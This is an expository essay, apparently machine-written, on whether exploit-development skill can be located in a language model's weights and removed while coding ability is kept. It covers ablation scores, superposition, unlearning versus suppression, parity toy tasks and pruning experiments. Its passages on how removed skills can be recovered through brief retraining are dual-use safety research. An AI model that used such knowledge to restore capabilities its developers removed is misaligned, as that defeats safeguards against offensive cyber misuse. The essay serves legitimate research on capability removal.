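# Localizing composite capabilities in network parameters for targeted removal

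## What it means for a skill to have a place in a network

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. During training, the network repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and an automatic procedure compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts every weight slightly to improve the answer. The network eventually becomes able to translate letters, answer questions about history and find faults in programs, but nobody decides in advance which weights will serve which ability. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their answers, look for such a division after training. Researchers in machine unlearning try to remove particular knowledge or abilities from a trained model. Both groups want to know whether an ability has parts of its own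 that a developer could delete without harming the rest of the model.

For programming, the practical question is whether a developer can remove exploit development from a model and keep its coding ability. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) uses coding as an example of a trade-off between safety and usefulness, because strong coding ability is highly valuable to legitimate users but can also be misused in offensive cyber operations. At least one developer has tried to separate coding from cyber capabilities. When Anthropic released *Claude Opus 4.7*, which it advertises for its gains in software engineering, it disclosed that it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training. Anthropic wrote that a later model, Claude Opus 5, had no specific training on cyber tasks and that any cyber skill it showed probably reflected general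 gains in capability.

### The parts of exploit development

An exploit turns a flaw in a program into something an attacker can use, such as access to files that should be out of reach. Developing one is a composite capability, meaning a skill that depends on several more general skills that other tasks also use. Textbooks suggest how much of the skill is general. Erickson's *Hacking* begins with a long chapter on ordinary programming: control structures, variables, functions, pointers, how a running program divides its memory, files and permissions. The chapters on exploitation, networks and countermeasures come later, and the book uses a debugger throughout. Payer's *Software Security* (2021) is largely for people who build and defend systems, and it covers much of the same ground because a programmer who wants to prevent memory errors has to understand what an attacker could do with them.

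Planning and tool use hardly appear in a table of contents, but they matter for an AI agent working alone. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark of 898 real vulnerabilities, describes exploitation as a task that requires reasoning about memory layout, adapting while the program runs, and sustaining progress over a long horizon. The agents receive source code, build scripts and a live target that they can query repeatedly.

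The specialist part of exploitation is what remains after subtracting general skills such as reading code, modeling memory, debugging, planning and using tools. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides exploitation of a browser's JavaScript engine into five tiers: reaching the flawed code, triggering the bug, gaining limited control inside the engine, extending that control beyond it, and taking over the program. The lower tiers resemble what any developer does to reproduce a bug report. The specialist part lies mostly in the higher tiers, in turning a malfunction into control and getting past defenses. Removing exploitation while sparing ordinary coding would require deleting this specialist part or its links to the general skills.

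All this describes how people teach and grade the subject, and a network may divide the work differently. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) sorts his test problems into arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times without assuming that the model sorts them that way.

### Weights, activations and directions

Weights stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the numbers that the network computes afresh for each input. Current language models are transformers, which split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carry a long list of numbers, a vector, for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its result to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel, since every layer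 takes its input from the sum of everything before it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, one layer does this:

new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

The attention output is a sum over attention heads, which work in parallel and copy information from one token's stream to another's. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) handles each token separately and consists of neurons. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron as a pair of weight vectors, a key *k* and a value *v*. The key determines how strongly the neuron responds to the stream *x*, giving an activation *s* = σ(*x*·*k*), where σ is a response function. The neuron then adds *s* times *v* to the stream.

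This additive layout makes the parts easy to switch off, because setting a neuron to zero deletes one term from a sum. A component is any part of a network that an experimenter can switch off separately, such as a weight, a neuron, an attention head, a layer or an added module. Ablation means switching a component off, by setting it to zero or to an average value, to see what the model loses.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes components, which are places where computation happens, from features, which are hypotheses about the variables a model uses. A component need not correspond to anything meaningful. A feature is a property of the input or task that the model represents, usually as a direction in activation space. If *d* is a unit vector in that direction, *x*·*d* measures how strongly the activation *x* represents the property, and an experimenter can ablate the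 direction by replacing *x* with *x* − (*x*·*d*)*d*. A direction often spans many neurons, and one neuron often takes part in several features. A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that together carry out a task.

The gradient gives, for every weight, the rate at which the model's error on some data would change if that weight changed slightly. Training uses it to move each weight in the direction that lowers the error. Gradients also provide a faster way to find important components. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, score a component by the absolute change in average error when they ablate it. When a model has too many components to ablate one by one, they estimate the change by multiplying the gradient by the weights, which scores every component from a single gradient calculation. The estimate can be wrong when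 the effect of a small change to the weights doesn't predict the effect of removing the component completely.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) retrains a model by freezing a weight matrix *W* and learning a correction *BA*, so that the model computes with *W* + *BA*. *B* has only a few columns and *A* equally few rows, which keeps the number of trainable parameters small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 correction has 65,536 parameters, compared with about 16.8 million in *W*. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) notes that many such corrections can share one base model, but that a correction this small may lack the capacity for abilities on the scale of a model's original training. Deleting the correction restores *W* exactly, but whether this also removes a skill depends on how much of the skill *W* already held.

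### Necessity, selectivity and sufficiency

The claim that a skill sits in a certain set of components needs three kinds of evidence. Necessity means ablating the set destroys the skill. Selectivity means other skills survive the ablation. Sufficiency means the set restores the skill.

Even necessity takes some care, because a network that loses any sizable piece of itself gets worse at most things. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, therefore compare each circuit with a random set of components from outside it, equal in number and in its mixture of types:

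necessity = (accuracy with the random set off − accuracy with the circuit off) ÷ accuracy of the intact model

The method of ablation can also mislead. Setting a component to zero may push later activations outside their normal range. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) raises this objection to earlier reports of a "language region" in these models. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with average values instead of zeros and reached the same conclusions.

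To measure selectivity, Quirke takes the damage to the target and subtracts the largest damage to any other kind of problem. This is stricter than subtracting the mean, which can hide severe damage to one skill when several others are intact. The following invented scores give the percentage of tasks that a coding model solves when different sets of components, all of equal size, are switched off.

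| Switched off | Exploit development | Debugging | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 75 | 80 |
| Random set | 57 | 73 | 78 |
| Set A | 6 | 15 | 31 |
| Set B | 9 | 72 | 77 |
| Set C | 55 | 71 | 12 |

Set A scores slightly higher than set B on necessity for exploit development, at (57 − 6) ÷ 60 = 0.85 against 0.80, but set B is far more selective. Ablating set B lowers the exploit development score by 51 points and other scores by at most 3, a selectivity of 51 − 3 = 48. Ablating set A lowers exploit development by 54 points and debugging by 60, a selectivity of 54 − 60 = −6, so set A probably handles code in general.

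Real circuits can behave like set A. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks in five models, and most of the circuits were necessary for their tasks at the level of attention heads and whole MLP blocks. But with one circuit-finding method, ablating a task's own circuit lowered performance on that task by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. With another method, the difference was 5.4 points. Similarly, one of the "language region" reports identified parameters whose removal damaged performance across many languages, but it did not check whether the damage was confined to language.

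Set B is still weaker evidence than it looks, because exploit development takes many steps and small drops in per-step accuracy compound. Suppose a task requires twenty steps in a row and the model gets each right 97 percent of the time. It then completes 54 percent of its attempts. If an ablation does mild, general damage that lowers per-step accuracy to 90 percent, the completion rate falls to 12 percent, while success on a one-step task falls only from 97 to 90 percent. The ablation could therefore seem to affect only exploit development even if it damaged nothing specific to that skill.

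Removing set C ruins database queries but leaves exploit development nearly intact, which helps to rule out the explanation that exploit development is merely the more fragile skill. A pair of opposite losses like this is called a double dissociation, a term from neuropsychology, where the evidence typically comes from two patients with opposite deficits. Double dissociations are hard to obtain. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) applies a similar rule to six candidate mechanisms in language models, requiring the matching deficit to exceed the others, and only one of its 300 pairwise tests for double dissociation passed.

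A composite capability cannot be doubly dissociated from a skill it requires. Exploit development depends on debugging, so any ablation that destroys debugging also destroys exploit development. A double dissociation is possible between exploit development and database queries, because exploit development does not require them. A better control than a required skill is a harmless task of equal length and difficulty, such as tracking down an obscure fault in a large program.

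To test whether a proposed circuit is sufficient, *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) keeps only the circuit's attention heads, replaces the other heads with their averages, and checks whether the original performance remains. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) instead tests sufficiency by restoring selected components and checking whether a correct answer returns. It also counts the examples that pass both this test and the one for necessity, since high pass rates on the two tests could come from different examples.

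Restoring a component's activation can repair a skill without showing that the component performs it. In one of Quirke's cases, ablating five attention heads in a model with seven billion parameters lowered its score by 1.875 nats (a unit of log-probability) on clock-time problems and by at most 0.486 on any other kind. Restoring the leading head's own activation while the model processed the prompt repaired 82 percent of the damage. He then moved that head's activation from an addition problem into a subtraction problem. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 in a control where the two prompts asked for the same computation. The head evidently carried broad context rather than the operation of adding. Deleting a head like this one may disable a skill but leave most of its mechanism intact elsewhere in the network.

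A skill is localized when removing a small set of components destroys it and leaves other skills nearly intact. Two skills are entangled when no available cut removes one without damaging the other, so whether they count as entangled depends on how finely the experimenter can cut. Li and Subramani's models each have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks but more than 229,000 neurons, and circuits made of neurons did prove specific to their tasks. Entanglement can also depend on chance. In small networks that Michaud and colleagues trained on artificial puzzles, the same two skills were entangled from some random starting points and separable from others.

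### Removing a skill or blocking it

Unlearning experiments use two datasets. The forget set represents the skill to be removed, such as exploit write-ups, and the retain set represents the skills to be kept, such as ordinary code and its documentation.

The forget set may represent a fact, a skill or a disposition. A fact is a single item, such as which version of a program contains a known flaw, and a question can test for it. A skill is a procedure that works on new cases, so a test needs problems the model has not met. A disposition is a tendency to act in some way, such as writing insults or refusing dangerous requests, and a test has to measure how often the model does so when it could do otherwise. The three need different treatment. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) argues this for dangerous knowledge and toxicity, and its method for dangerous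 knowledge targets the internal representations that support factual recall. Confusing a skill with a disposition is a worse mistake here than confusing it with a fact, because a model that refuses every request for an exploit scores zero on a test of exploit development but may have lost none of the skill.

Removing a skill therefore means taking away its machinery, whereas suppression leaves the machinery in place and blocks its use. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) ranks the possible outcomes from suppressed behavior through weakened internal representations to true forgetting, and places most gradient-based unlearning methods at the lowest level. Suppression can hold against a user who only types ordinary prompts, but true forgetting would also have to hold against someone who can alter the weights.

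To judge whether a skill has been removed, researchers need a model without it for comparison. They can get one through data filtering, which means training a model from scratch without the forget data. Roland and colleagues call separately trained models of this kind a gold standard, because a model that never saw the data has nothing hidden for an attacker to recover. However, this approach requires a full training run for every combination of abilities that a developer wants to offer. Filtering also depends on finding the data to exclude, and in collections this large some of the harmful material is likely to be missed.

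*Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", points out an awkward consequence of this standard. If unlearning means matching a model trained without the forget set, then any ability that the forget set contributed to must decline. If exploit write-ups made a model better at debugging, a faithfully unlearned model would be worse at it, and a developer who wants to keep the improvement is asking for something other than unlearning in this strict sense. The standard also allows some ability to write exploits to remain, because a model trained without the write-ups may still work out some exploits unaided if it is good at reading code, modeling memory and planning.

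A relearning test can detect remnants of a skill that an ordinary test misses. The experimenter trains the model briefly on the forgotten skill and measures how quickly it returns. Michaud and colleagues gave their pruned networks 1,000 further steps of training, too few to learn the puzzle from scratch, so any recovery had to draw on mechanisms that the pruning had left behind. Roland and colleagues train every model on the same small sample, about half a million tokens in their larger experiments, and record the best result. They expect even filtered models to recover part of a skill if the attacker has much more data or computing power. That is especially likely for a composite capability, because the model still has all the general parts and has to learn only the specialist part. An edited model is therefore best compared with a filtered model given the same brief training. If the edited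 model recovers faster, it has kept some of what it learned from the forget set.

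## Why skills built from other skills share components

Training favors accurate predictions, and most training recipes also penalize large weights. Neither pressure depends on which neurons do which job, so training doesn't favor keeping debugging and exploit development in separate neurons. Separating them may even increase the penalty, because a network that uses the same neurons for both can often predict as accurately with smaller weights.

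### Reuse costs less than duplication

Weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the error that training minimizes. Shenouda, Parhi and colleagues (2023), in *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks*, worked out how this penalty treats a neuron that serves several outputs. Their result covers ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. If such a neuron has input weights of length *a* and output weights of length *b*, only the product *ab* affects what the network does, since doubling one and halving the other changes nothing. For a given product, the penalty (*a*² + *b*²)/2 is smallest when *a* = *b*, and it then equals *ab*. With every neuron's input weights rescaled to length 1, the cost of a layer is therefore

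cost = ‖*v*₁‖ + ‖*v*₂‖ + … + ‖*v*ₖ‖

where each *v* is the list of one neuron's output weights. Suppose two skills both need the same intermediate result, such as whether a program has already released a block of memory. One neuron that supplies both skills has output weights (1, 1) and costs √2, or about 1.41. Two copies with output weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) cost 2. For a hundred skills the figures are 10 and 100.

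Networks also tend to learn shared computations earlier in training. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) derives an approximate rule in which the time a network takes to learn a reusable computation is proportional to the computation's difficulty divided by the share of training examples that need it. All the examples that need the computation push the weights in the same direction, so a computation shared by many skills gets a stronger push than a separate copy used by only one. The difficulty depends on what the network can already do. In the paper's example, a network that has to compute *x*⁸ may learn squaring and apply it repeatedly much more easily than it learns the eighth power directly.

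However, networks don't always reuse a component when they could. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, trained small networks to add two separate pairs of numbers, *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, where one adding routine could have served both. They then froze the weights and searched for the subset that each sum needed. When they deleted the weights for the first sum from a recurrent network, its accuracy fell to 2 percent on that sum but stayed at about 100 percent on the second, showing that it had learned addition twice. In a companion experiment, addition and multiplication used the same inputs and outputs, and the two operations shared many weights in the first and last layers but fewer in between. They conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs lie than on how similar the operations are, because a network has to learn to route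 data to a common routine before it can reuse it.

The two results are compatible. In Shenouda and colleagues' analysis, all the outputs draw on the same input, so reuse requires no routing. A transformer is closer to this case because every layer reads from and writes to one residual stream. Li and Subramani found overlapping circuits in language models, which also suggests reuse, although some duplication is likely.

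### Neurons that respond to unrelated inputs

Reuse explains why related skills share components. Unrelated skills also share them, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several features with no obvious connection. Deleting a polysemantic neuron to remove one feature damages the others.

Damage to other features is sometimes avoidable. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes a layer of two neurons that represents two features along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). These directions are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons, so each neuron responds to both features. Switching off the first neuron halves both features, as measured along their own directions. Because the directions are at right angles, an experimenter who finds them can instead ablate the first direction, which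 removes the first feature completely and leaves the second intact.

A neuron may also become polysemantic by accident. Shi and colleagues describe networks that had enough neurons for every feature to have its own, but random starting weights placed several features on one neuron and training left them there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise warns that polysemantic neurons don't by themselves show that a layer has too few neurons for its features.

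### More features than dimensions

In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions must overlap. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the counting argument that when features outnumber neurons, they can't each have their own, so some neurons must respond to several features. Choosing different axes doesn't prevent the overlap, because a space can't have more mutually perpendicular directions than dimensions.

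The overlap persists through training because most features are rare. Shi and colleagues consider two features that point in opposite directions along a single dimension, each present in a fraction *p* of inputs. A network that drops one feature has an expected error of *p*. A network that keeps both errs only when both are present, for a total error of 2*p*². If each feature appears in 1 percent of inputs, the error is 0.01 when one feature is dropped and 0.0002 when both are kept.

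Deleting a feature is another matter, as an invented example with three features in two dimensions shows. Suppose that a layer with two neurons represents whether a program contains an exploitable memory error (E), a faulty loop (L) or a slow database query (Q), using directions 120 degrees apart:

E = (1, 0)  L = (−0.5, 0.87)  Q = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer measures each feature by projecting the activation onto that feature's direction and replacing negative values with zero. For a program with only a faulty loop, the activation is (−0.5, 0.87). The raw readings are −0.5 for E, 1 for L and −0.5 for Q, which become 0, 1 and 0. All three features can be read perfectly as long as only one is present. Ablating E sets the first coordinate to zero, which changes the readings of the two features that should have survived as follows.

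| The program contains | L and Q before the ablation | L and Q after it |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty loop only | 1 and 0 | 0.75 and 0 |
| Slow query only | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0.75 |
| Both | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 |

Further training could repair the first two rows by making the later layer multiply its readings by 4/3. It could not repair the third row this way, because the activation for a program with both faults is now (0, 0), the same as for a program with neither, so no later computation can distinguish the two.

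In larger layers the damage is spread more thinly. If two directions of length 1 have overlap *c* (their inner product), ablating one lowers the reading of the other from 1 to 1 − *c*². Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on the sum of all the squared overlaps in a layer. Dividing it by the number of features gives the average total loss that deleting one feature inflicts on the rest:

average total loss ≥ (number of features ÷ number of dimensions) − 1

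The bound is 0.5 in the example, which matches two features losing a quarter each. For 40,960 features in 4,096 dimensions, it is 9, equivalent to losing nine whole features. But if the other 40,959 features share that loss evenly, each loses about 0.02 percent, which would hardly affect the model.

The overlap is probably uneven. Shi and colleagues report that features which rarely occur together can point in opposite directions with little harm, while those which often do sometimes point in similar directions and support one another. Signs of an exploitable flaw presumably occur with debugging features far more often than with features for cooking recipes. If so, superposition makes removing a skill most harmful to the skills closest to it, which are also the ones a developer most wants to keep.

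### Compositional multitask sparse parity

These effects are hard to study in a language model because real skills have no agreed list of parts. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark therefore built an artificial task whose parts are known exactly. The task uses parity, which is 1 if a group of bits contains an odd number of ones and 0 if the number is even. Parity is hard to learn because knowing only some of the bits doesn't help predict it, so someone who knows 15 of 16 random bits can still only guess the parity of all 16.

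An earlier version of the task gives the network a string of control bits followed by task bits. Exactly one control bit is on, and it selects the group of task bits the network should use. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) treats each group as a separate skill, and in its mathematical model no skill affects how quickly another is learned. Michaud and colleagues turned this task into compositional multitask sparse parity by giving the groups no bits in common and allowing several control bits to be on at once. When several are on, the network must output the parity of all the bits in the selected groups combined.

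A small version has three control bits and nine task bits in groups of three. Suppose that skill 0 uses the task bits in positions 1, 4 and 8, skill 1 uses positions 2, 5 and 9, and skill 2 uses positions 3, 6 and 7. One string of task bits then has different answers under different control bits:

| Control bits | Task bits | Bits that count | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 101110110 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
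| 010 | 101110110 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 001 | 101110110 | 1, 0, 1 | 0 |
| 110 | 101110110 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 111 | 101110110 | all nine | 0 |

The first three rows are atomic tasks and the last two are composite tasks. A network can solve a composite task by working out the atomic answers and taking their parity. In the last row, the atomic answers are 1, 1 and 0. The number of ones is even, so the composite answer is 0.

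The main training experiment used four control bits, 64 task bits and groups of four, so the composite task required the parity of 16 bits. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks, each with two hidden layers of 128 neurons, on the four atomic tasks and the composite task together. Within two billion examples, 27 of the 40 learned the composite task, and most of those needed fewer than 200 million. When the researchers trained 40 networks on the composite task alone, none learned it.

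Their explanation is that the networks compute the four atomic parities in the first layer and combine them in the second, so they never have to learn a 16-bit parity directly. Networks with only one hidden layer have less room to do this, and they learned more slowly and somewhat less often (19 of 40, or 16 of 40 when the researchers widened the layer to match the total parameter count). But the single-layer networks still did better with the atomic tasks than without them, which suggests that broad training also helps in some way besides letting one layer build on another's results. Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and note that self-driving cars don't need to learn from large collections of text. The experiment shows that a composite skill can depend so heavily on its parts that a network can't feasibly learn it without them.

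### Pruning one skill and keeping another

For the second experiment, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two skill trees. One contained the atomic tasks 0, 1 and 2 and their composite {0,1,2}, and the other contained tasks 3, 4 and 5 and their composite {3,4,5}. The trees used different control and task bits, so neither needed anything the other computed.

The researchers tried to keep {0,1,2} and remove {3,4,5}. They measured how much each neuron mattered to {0,1,2}, deleted neurons starting with the least important, and then briefly trained the remaining network to recover accuracy. They pruned as far as they could while still recovering 98 percent accuracy on {0,1,2}. Even then, additional training often restored part of {3,4,5}. Some neurons mattered to most of the tasks in both trees. This overlap arose because nothing in training rewarded keeping the skills separate, not because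 one skill needed another, since the trees had no logical connection.

Entanglement varied widely between networks. Michaud and colleagues repeated the experiment with five network widths and five random seeds, which fix the starting weights and the order of the examples. In some networks the maximum pruning removed {3,4,5} permanently, and in others the skill could still return.

They then tried to separate the skills with a group-lasso penalty, which adds up the length of each neuron's complete list of weights:

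penalty = Σ over neurons of √(sum of that neuron's squared weights)

Unlike a plain sum of squares, this total falls when the same amount of squared weight is concentrated in fewer neurons. Two neurons of length 1 add 2 to the total, while a single neuron of length √2 adds 1.41. Training with this penalty therefore drives whole neurons to zero. After 10,000 steps of training on {0,1,2} with the penalty, the networks tolerated heavier pruning, and the researchers could not recover {3,4,5} at any level of pruning.

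The choice of training data matters as much here as the penalty. Like weight decay, group lasso favors sharing. It gives the neuron that serves two skills a penalty of 1.68, compared with 2.83 for two separate copies. Group lasso separated the trees because the extra training data contained only {0,1,2}, so weights that served only {3,4,5} added to the penalty without reducing the error. A developer who removes exploit development wants to keep almost everything else, so the retain set would include every general skill that exploitation depends on.

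Michaud and colleagues also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about one billion parameters, to specialize it in predicting Python code. The model's error rose quickly as they deleted neurons. Group-lasso training slowed this rise but slightly reduced accuracy before pruning. A short period of ordinary training after pruning restored performance more efficiently. The model recovered even after losing 80 percent of its MLP neurons.

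Choosing the right neurons mattered little. In one comparison, the researchers removed half of the neurons and a fifth of the residual stream's dimensions, choosing them either by estimated importance for Python or at random. The model pruned by importance took 5,365 steps of further training to return to the original error of about 1.3 nats per token. At the same point, the randomly pruned model had an error of 1.301. Michaud and colleagues conclude that Python ability doesn't appear to sit in a distinct set of neurons, or at least not in one that their scores can identify. Inaccurate scores may be part of the reason. The scores correlated well with the true effect of ablation for neurons (0.80 on a logarithmic scale), but the correlation was only 0.05 for dimensions of the residual stream. The researchers also tested the pruned models only on Python, so the experiment doesn't measure how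 much other ability the models lost.

### Deleting only the combination

Removing exploit development is a harder problem than either of these experiments poses, because a model developer has to keep the component skills and delete only what combines them. On the parity task, this would mean keeping the atomic tasks 0, 1, 2 and 3 and removing the composite {0,1,2,3}. Michaud and colleagues don't test this case. Their pruning experiments keep one composite and try to remove an entire unrelated tree.

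A network designed by hand can illustrate what would be left to delete. Suppose that its early layers compute the parity of each group, pass on the result if that group's control bit is on, and pass on 0 otherwise. Let *s* be the sum of the four results. On an atomic task *s* is either 0 or 1 and is already the answer. On the composite task *s* can be anything from 0 to 4, and the network has to determine whether it is odd:

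answer = *s* − 2·ReLU(*s* − 1) + 2·ReLU(*s* − 2) − 2·ReLU(*s* − 3)

For *s* = 3, for instance, this gives 3 − 4 + 2 − 0 = 1. The three ReLU terms are three neurons that output zero on all atomic tasks, and they are the only components that just the composite skill uses. Deleting them leaves every atomic task unchanged, while the composite output becomes *s*. If any output above 0.5 counts as "odd", the network is now right for 9 of the 16 possible combinations of atomic answers, or 56 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. By the usual definition, the composite skill was localized, and deleting only three neurons removed it.

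The pruned network has less to relearn because it still computes the four atomic parities. A table that gives the parity for every setting of 16 bits has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 rows, while a table for the four atomic parities has only 2⁴ = 16. The network also doesn't have to learn which 16 of the 64 task bits matter. Networks don't learn parity by filling in tables, so the ratio of rows doesn't predict the ratio of training times, but the contrast between 27 successes in 40 and none also suggests that relearning is easier.

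Data filtering would not avoid the problem, since a network trained only on the four atomic tasks would face the same 16 rows.

Language models show a similar pattern. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) taught a model with 1.5 billion parameters to answer questions about invented people. One atomic skill was recalling facts from training, and the other was using facts supplied with the question. The composite skill required both in a single chain of reasoning. A model trained on the two atomic skills answered 35 percent of composite questions of a familiar form, compared with 90 percent for a model trained on about 181,000 composite examples, so the composite skill required something that the atomic skills didn't provide. But 50 composite examples improved the first model markedly, and with 12,800, about 7 percent of the full set, it roughly matched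 the second on average across familiar and unfamiliar kinds of question.

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) agrees that atomic knowledge is necessary but not sufficient. Its models had to train on combinations of atomic skills before they could use those skills in deeper, unseen combinations. When the training data left out one way of passing intermediate results between steps, performance fell, and training on short combinations that included it largely restored performance. The model therefore learns the combining step, and a developer could in principle target it for removal, but training on a few suitable examples may restore it.

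A missing component skill may be harder to replace than a missing way of combining skills. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught small language models to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forward from the starting number, backward from the result, or by either method chosen at random. They then trained the models on longer puzzles with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. Models taught both methods learned which one suited each puzzle and reached at least 95 percent accuracy. Models taught only one leveled off at about 60 percent (forward) or 50 percent (backward), and none developed the method it lacked. The models were small and the task was narrow, but the result suggests that the difficulty of restoring exploit development after removal depends heavily on whether it is only a way of combining general skills or also includes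 component skills of its own, such as techniques for defeating particular defenses.

### How fixed the entanglement is

The variation between random seeds and the effect of group lasso show that skills usually share components but don't have to. Michaud and colleagues also note that they used a simple greedy pruning method and that a more sophisticated one might do better.

Training data can affect whether a network reuses a skill. Minniti and colleagues built a parity task in which each "child" problem combined the answer to a "parent" problem with a new parity. When child problems were only 1.1 times as common as parent problems, the networks learned the parents first, as they would if they were reusing the parent solutions. When child problems were five times as common, the networks learned most of the children first, apparently by a direct route that bypassed the parents. The correct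 answers were the same in both cases. If a real model learned exploit development by such a direct route, a developer might be able to delete that skill without impairing debugging, although the model would lose the efficiency of reuse.

A network's architecture also affects how much its skills share components. *Understanding AI from the Inside* attributes superposition to designs that place no constraint on how a network packs its features, and constraining the weights or activations can reduce it. Gradient routing and similar training methods go further by assigning particular skills to particular parameters. Such methods can undo entanglement that arises from chance, limited space or economical reuse of parameters, but a composite skill will still depend on the general skills it is built from.

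## Finding a skill in neurons, attention heads and weights

Most researchers who look for a skill in a trained model score its components on both a forget set and a retain set. They switch off the components that matter much more to the forget set, then test the model on both sets. This procedure requires no further training and can run on a single graphics card. It has produced models that can't write a working Python function but still choose the sensible ending to a short description of everyday life. It is harder to tell whether such a model has lost the skill of coding or only something smaller that coding requires. Michaud and colleagues instead scored the neurons of Llama-3.2-1B on Python alone, and their choice of neurons mattered little.

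### Scores and how they fail

The most direct score comes from ablating a component *c* and measuring the model's average error *L* on a dataset:

ablation score of *c* = *L* with *c* switched off − *L* of the intact model

Many researchers measure accuracy instead of error, and the score is then the fall in accuracy. Either way, scoring each component takes a separate run through the test data. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, has 1,024 attention heads, so scoring them all takes 1,024 runs.

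For single weights, researchers fall back on the gradient estimate. If the error kept changing at its present rate while a weight *w* shrank to zero, ablating the weight would change the error by

estimated score of *w* = −*w* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Researchers usually rank the weights by the absolute value of this number. However, the rate at which the error changes rarely stays the same as a weight goes to zero. Suppose the error is (*w* − 1)² and training has brought *w* to 1. The slope there is 0, so the estimated score is 0, but removing the weight raises the error from 0 to 1. Training moves weights toward such points, where the average slope on the training data is zero. Slopes from different examples can also cancel. If the slope is positive for half of the examples and negative for the other half, the weight's score may be near zero even though every example depends on it.

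The estimate for a set of weights is the sum of the estimates for its members, so it leaves out any interaction between them. Suppose a model solves 60 percent of coding tasks, and either of two heads can find the line where a program defines a variable. Ablating one head doesn't lower the score, because the other can still find the line, but ablating both might lower it to zero. If the tasks need both heads instead, ablating either one lowers the score by 60 points, and the two effects add up to 120 points, twice the largest possible drop. Measuring the effects by actually ablating components has the same problem if the experimenter ablates them one at a time. A partial remedy is to remove a few components, score the rest again, and repeat, because a backup component will get a high score once the model relies on it.

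The researcher also has to combine the forget and retain scores. Suppose neuron A scores 0.02 on the forget set and 0.001 on the retain set, while neuron B scores 2 and 1. A ranks first by ratio (20 against 2), although removing it would hardly change anything. Ranking by difference puts B first (1 against 0.019), although removing it would also hurt the retained skills. Some researchers instead list the top few percent of components for each dataset and delete those that appear only on the forget list. This protects the components that matter most to general text, but a component on the forget list is deleted even if it only just misses the retain list.

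### Coding and mathematics in 2024

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, used a ratio to remove coding from language models with between 125 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They observed that most neurons stay at or near zero on most inputs, and took a neuron's average distance from zero as its importance:

score = average |activation| on code ÷ (average |activation| on general text + ε)

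The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The code came from GitHub, and the general text came from the Pile, a large mixed collection, excluding its GitHub portion. The researchers deleted the 2 percent of MLP neurons with the highest scores, recomputed the scores in case other neurons had taken over the deleted neurons' function, and repeated this until no MLP neurons remained.

In the largest OPT model tested, with 6.7 billion parameters, removing neurons could cut accuracy at predicting the next token of code by about 80 percent, with a loss of about 20 percent on general text. When the loss on general text was limited to 5 percent, the loss on code was about 35 percent. Accuracy on code fell gradually as more neurons were removed, rather than collapsing when a particular small group was deleted.

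The results depended on which parts of the model Pochinkov and Schoots cut. For each model, they looked for the point where the loss on code exceeded the loss on general text by the widest margin. In a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model, that margin was 59.6 points for MLP neurons and 28.4 for neurons inside attention heads. Cutting whole heads gave an even smaller margin. In the similarly sized Pythia-1.4B, the margins for MLP and attention neurons were about equal, at 46.2 and 46.6. OPT was trained with dropout, which randomly switches neurons off, while Pythia was not. Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that dropout makes neurons more specialized, though the two models also differ in other ways.

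A neuron's average activation can also badly understate its importance. When researchers used the method to make Llama 2 7B less toxic, removing half a percent of the MLP and attention neurons lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, only from 33.6 to 33.0. Removing another half percent lowered the score to zero, and the model produced garbled text. They suspect that the second removal included a few critical MLP neurons with very large activations.

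Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, looked for mathematical reasoning in single weights. If *W* is a weight and *X* is the list of values that its input takes over the tokens of an example, the weight's score on that example is

score = |*W*| × ‖*X*‖

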